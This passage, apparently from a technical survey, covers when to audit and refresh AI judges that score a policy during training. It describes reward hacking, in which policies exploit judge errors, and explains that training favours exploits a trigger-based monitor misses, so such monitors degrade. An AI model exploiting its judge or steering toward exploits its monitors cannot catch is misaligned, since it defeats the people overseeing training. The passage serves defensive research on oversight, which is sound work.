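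Suppose a policy moves 0.01 units per step, so 100 steps take it one unit, which is 1 nat. If the developer raises the learning rate so that the policy moves twice as fast, the judge's errors also grow twice as fast and each step acts on them twice as strongly, so s quadruples. The best interval falls from 100 steps to 50, which is still one unit of distance. A schedule set in units would need no change, but a schedule of one audit per 100 steps would let the policy move two units, or 4 nats, between audits.

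Scheduling audits by distance also prevents pointless ones. Zeng and colleagues refreshed labels every 30 to 125 steps and saw no benefit, which they attributed to the model having hardly changed. A schedule based on distance would have skipped most of those refreshes.

The distance the policy has moved determines only when the next routine audit is due. Reaching a given distance is not evidence that the judge has failed, since the KL divergence at which exploitation took hold differed widely between policy-judge pairs. A new judge or a new set of prompts calls for an immediate audit, however little the policy has moved.

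### Waiting for the labels

Suppose labels arrive 100 steps after people receive the outputs, and training continues in the meantime. Any repair then suits the policy as it was 100 steps earlier. Instead of starting again from zero, the harm starts at 0.2 × 100, or $20 per step. With a delay of L steps, the average cost per step becomes

A/T + sT/2 + sL

The last term, the cost of slow labels, does not depend on T, so more frequent audits can't reduce it. The best interval is still 100 steps, but the cost doubles from $20 to $40 per step.

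Pausing training until the labels arrive avoids this harm but leaves computers idle, which adds to A, the cost of each audit. If the pause costs $3,000, A rises to $4,000 and the best interval doubles to 200 steps. The average cost is then $40 per step, the same as without pausing, so in this example pausing is worthwhile only if it costs less than $3,000.

The developer could also keep training during the audit and return to the audited checkpoint if the audit finds a problem. Discarding 100 steps costs $10,000, but if one audit in five finds a problem, the average cost is $2,000 per audit, which is less than the cost of pausing.

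### Recalibrating when errors rise

The simplest trigger is a rise in the judge's measured error. *PromptOps* compares this trigger with a schedule for recalibrating a judge by rewriting its prompt. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 500 turns of German and English shopping conversations from 1 to 5, and the average of three human annotations served as the correct rating. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated conversations.

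The schedule recalibrated the judge after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, with each gap about 50% longer than the last. The trigger recalibrated it whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 labels reached 0.4 or 0.6 points. The table shows the median error over the whole stream for two ways of rewriting the prompt.

| Recalibration rule | Rewriting the whole prompt | Rewriting only the rubric |
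|---|---|---|
| Last 20 labels, threshold 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Last 20 labels, threshold 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Last 50 labels, threshold 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Last 50 labels, threshold 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Schedule | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Seven of the eight triggers matched or beat the schedule. But the best trigger also caused the most recalibrations, so its advantage may come partly from their frequency rather than their timing. The 0.59 is uncertain because the paper elsewhere reports 0.55 for what appears to be the same condition.

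Frequent recalibration also carries a risk, because a judge fitted closely to recent outputs can do badly when the outputs change. On the scheduled runs, rewriting the rubric had brought the judge's error to 58% below the original prompt's just before the outputs changed, but just afterwards the error was 12% above the original prompt's. In a different kind of stream, the first recalibration after the change left the judge with about twice the original prompt's error, although later recalibrations reduced it again.

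The main limitation for scheduling audits is that the trigger received a human label for every output immediately, so it was used to decide when to refresh the judge, not when to buy labels. No policy was being trained against the judge either, so nothing pushed the outputs towards cases the judge gets wrong.

*PromptOps* also shows how much the choice of threshold matters. *When to Retrain* (2026) describes the same problem for ordinary prediction models, where a low threshold uses up the retraining budget on noise and a high one triggers retraining too late. A fixed schedule isn't affected by noise, but it also doesn't respond to real changes.

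### A drift trigger for image generators

The best evidence for triggers during training comes from models that generate images and judge their own output. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) trained one such model, Scale-RAE, for 2,000 steps. Its judging component scored how well each image matched the prompt. A panel of three other models, each trained to predict human preferences between images, served as the outside standard in place of people.

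In one experiment, Chen and Pan froze the judge during training. The rank correlation between its scores and the panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved about 12 nats from its starting point. The policy's score on GenEval, a benchmark of whether images match their prompts, fell by 7.6 points. They then tried KL penalties of various strengths on a judge that changed with the policy. No penalty kept the images from getting worse by the panel's standard without suppressing most of the learning.

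Refreshing the judge on its own labels did not stop its agreement with the panel from declining within every round. Chen and Pan ran five rounds of 2,000 steps, and between rounds they retrained the judge on current images that it had scored itself. Agreement recovered to a peak of 0.50 after the first refresh but only 0.19 after the fourth. This is evidence against letting a judge label its own training data, but not against refreshing it with human labels.

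Their solution was a controller that decides when to get outside scores and for which images. It works as follows:

1. For the first 250 steps, the judge changes along with the policy, because the two share weights. The controller then saves a copy, the locked judge, which supplies the rewards from that point on.
2. At each step, the policy generates 12 images for one prompt. The locked judge scores each image at four levels of added noise, and the controller adds up the four scores and standardizes the totals within the group.
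3. The live judge, which is still changing with the policy, also scores the finished images. The controller subtracts the locked judge's score from the live judge's to get a gap for each image.
4. The controller averages the squares of the 12 gaps and smooths the result over time, keeping 98% of the old value and adding 2% of the new one.
5. If the smoothed value is high compared with its last 200 values, the controller sends the three images with the largest gaps to the panel.
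6. The panel's scores, converted to the same scale, replace the locked judge's scores for those three images.
7. The controller fits a straight line that predicts the difference between the panel's score and the locked judge's from the size of the gap. It uses this line to correct the scores of the other nine images.

The panel scores 3 of the 12 images in each step that exceeds the threshold. To have it score 1/16 of all images, the controller sets the threshold so that about a quarter of steps exceed it. The threshold is relative to recent values, so the controller determines when the audit budget is used, but not its size.

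The table compares GenEval scores with those from a fixed schedule that used the same share of outside scores. The original model scored 49.5, and training without outside scores lowered this to 44.9.

| Share of images scored by the panel | Fixed schedule | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| 1/16 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
| 1/32 | 55.6 | 57.5 |
| 1/64 | 50.1 | 53.5 |

The controller's advantage was largest when outside scores were scarcest, and the same pattern held with a second image generator. At 1/16, the controller also beat the 56.0 reached when a separate 7-billion-parameter model scored every image during training.

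Only part of the advantage came from timing. At 1/16, replacing only the trigger with a fixed schedule reduced the advantage by 0.9 points. Choosing images at random instead of by their gaps reduced it by 1.3 points, and leaving the other images uncorrected reduced it by 1.0.

People took part only at the end, when three raters compared images for 100 prompts. Excluding ties, they judged the original model's images more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-judge policy's in 68% of comparisons. In 61%, they preferred the controller's images to those from the policy for which a separate model had scored every image. The panel agreed with the raters' majority on 76% of decided prompts, so it was a useful but imperfect substitute.

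Developers cannot just replace the panel with people, for two reasons. First, people would be too slow. At 1/16, the panel scored only about 1,300 images in the whole run, which people could manage, but each step took three seconds and needed the scores before the update. Second, the trigger compares a live judge with a locked one, and the live judge changes only because it shares weights with the policy. Most preference-based training uses a separate judge with fixed weights, so the gap would always be zero and the developer would need a different signal.

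### Weighing staleness against the cost of retraining

A cost rule calls for intervention once waiting costs more than intervening. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Katz, 2026) argues for this rule instead of routine maintenance or drift alarms.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, turned the idea into an algorithm called CARA. It assumes that labelled data arrive in batches along with unlabelled queries, the cases the model actually has to handle. For each query, CARA estimates the cost of keeping the old model as

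average over labelled examples of (similarity to the query × the model's error on the example)

CARA adds up these estimates for all the queries, then subtracts what the total would have been with the data the model was trained on. The difference is the staleness cost. In the paper's example, a model that predicts house prices has become inaccurate for studio apartments, but customers ask only about mansions. The staleness cost is therefore low, and retraining can wait. Similarly, an AI judge's errors do little harm if they affect only outputs that the policy rarely produces.

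The developer sets the cost of retraining in the same units as the cost of staleness. CARA then searches past data for the lowest-cost rule of one of three types: retraining when the current staleness cost passes a threshold, when the accumulated staleness cost passes a threshold, or at a fixed interval.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these with ADWIN and DDM, two drift detectors that trigger retraining when the data or the model's error rate changes. The table shows how much more each rule cost than the best schedule chosen with hindsight, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

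| Rule | Electricity prices | Flight delays | Forest types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARA, current staleness | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| CARA, accumulated staleness | 40% | 5% | 28% |
| CARA, fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| ADWIN | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| DDM | 157% | 100% | 57% |

The comparison favors CARA somewhat, because the total cost includes CARA's own estimate of staleness. On the forest data, ADWIN retrained 43 times and reached 80% accuracy, while the threshold on current staleness retrained 17 times and reached 66%. The drift detectors had higher total costs mainly because they can't account for the cost of retraining. A fixed interval did as well as any other rule on the flight-delay data, so a well-chosen schedule can be hard to beat when change is regular.

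Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the benefit of retraining instead of reacting to current errors. Their method, UPF, uses a simple regression to predict the error rate of each present or future model at each later date, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The inputs include when the model was trained, the time since then, and how much the data have shifted. At each date, UPF compares the total future cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current model, and retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.

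UPF had a lower total cost than every drift detector on all seven datasets, and than every version of CARA on six, though some of the margins were tiny. On the electricity data, when the retraining cost was low, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and had a total cost of 2.24, compared with 2.39 for the best drift detector shown, 2.54 for the best version of CARA and 1.93 for the best possible schedule. When the retraining cost was high, UPF almost never retrained and had a total cost of 2.69, compared with 2.68 for the best possible schedule and about 3.3 for the drift detectors.

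Neither method is ready to schedule human audits. Both receive fresh labelled data every period and decide only whether to retrain, but labels are a large part of what a re-audit costs. The data also changed for reasons unrelated to the model's mistakes. A forecast based on earlier rounds of policy training could easily miss a new exploit. The methods are better suited to deciding whether to refresh a judge after an audit has measured its errors.

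The accumulated version of CARA suggests a useful way to apply the square-root rule. In the first example, the harm over the best interval is 0.2 × 100²/2 = $1,000, which equals the cost of an audit and repair. A developer can therefore keep a running estimate of the harm since the last audit and audit again when it reaches that cost, A. If the policy speeds up, the estimate grows faster and the audit comes sooner.

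### What triggers miss

A trigger that relies on unusual outputs will miss exploits that look ordinary. Chen and Pan measured how improbable the frozen-judge policy's images were under the original model. The images scored 0.345, below the cutoff of 0.414 that 95% of the original model's own images met. The raters saw no distortion in either image in 87% of comparisons. The errors were mainly in what the images showed, such as an action or the position of an object.

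Triggers can also raise false alarms. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, responses grew longer while the judge stayed slightly too strict, so an alarm based on length could have prompted an unnecessary audit. Even a correct alarm may not justify a refresh. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that retraining may not help even after a change in the data is detected.

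A trigger can also get worse during training if it affects the rewards. Suppose a policy uses two exploits equally often, and the trigger catches the first 90% of the time and the second 5% of the time. A caught exploit gets a reward of −1 and an uncaught one gets +1, so the average rewards are −0.8 and +0.9. Under the usual assumption that training multiplies an output's probability by e^(β × reward), with β = 2, the second exploit becomes 30 times as common as the first. The share of exploits that the unchanged trigger catches then falls from 48% to 8%.

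None of these experiments tested for this effect, but it follows from how training works. Keeping the trigger out of the reward reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a developer who keeps only checkpoints that don't set off the trigger also selects for exploits that the trigger misses. Training can't select for outputs that avoid a random audit, because every output has the same chance of being sampled.

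### Combining routine audits with triggers

A combined schedule has a minimum number of random audits and uses triggers to buy extra labels:

1. Each time the policy has moved a set distance, people label a random sample of its current outputs.
2. Between these audits, the developer tracks label-free signals such as disagreement between judges, and re-scores an anchor set to check for a changed judge.
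3. If a signal crosses its threshold, people label an extra sample, partly random and partly from the outputs that set it off.
4. The developer uses a cost rule to decide whether the errors found are large enough to justify a refresh.
5. The next routine audit takes place even if no signal has crossed its threshold.

Suppose routine audits happen every 100 steps and always detect a failure. A failure that starts at a random point then lasts 50 steps on average. Adding a trigger that catches 60% of failures within about 10 steps reduces the average to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26 steps. With the trigger alone, the other 40% could last until the end of the run.

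Catching a failure early saves about 40 steps. If a failure does $100 of harm per step, catching it early saves $4,000, so an extra audit costing $1,000 pays for itself if at least one alarm in four is real. If fewer are real, the trigger needs a higher threshold.

The closest real example is the weekly review at Netflix that Kong and colleagues describe. People label a sample every week, and an alert triggers a refresh. Kong and colleagues also check newly added titles separately because they expect problems to appear there first. An expert reviews each new version of the judge before it is used, and the old version stays available in case the new one does worse.

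That trial tested the routine part of the design with human raters, but no alert went off, and Kong and colleagues leave training the generator against the judge for future work. Chen and Pan tested triggered scoring during training, but they used models as the outside scorers and had no minimum random sample. Nobody has yet tested the whole design with human labels while a policy trains against the judge.
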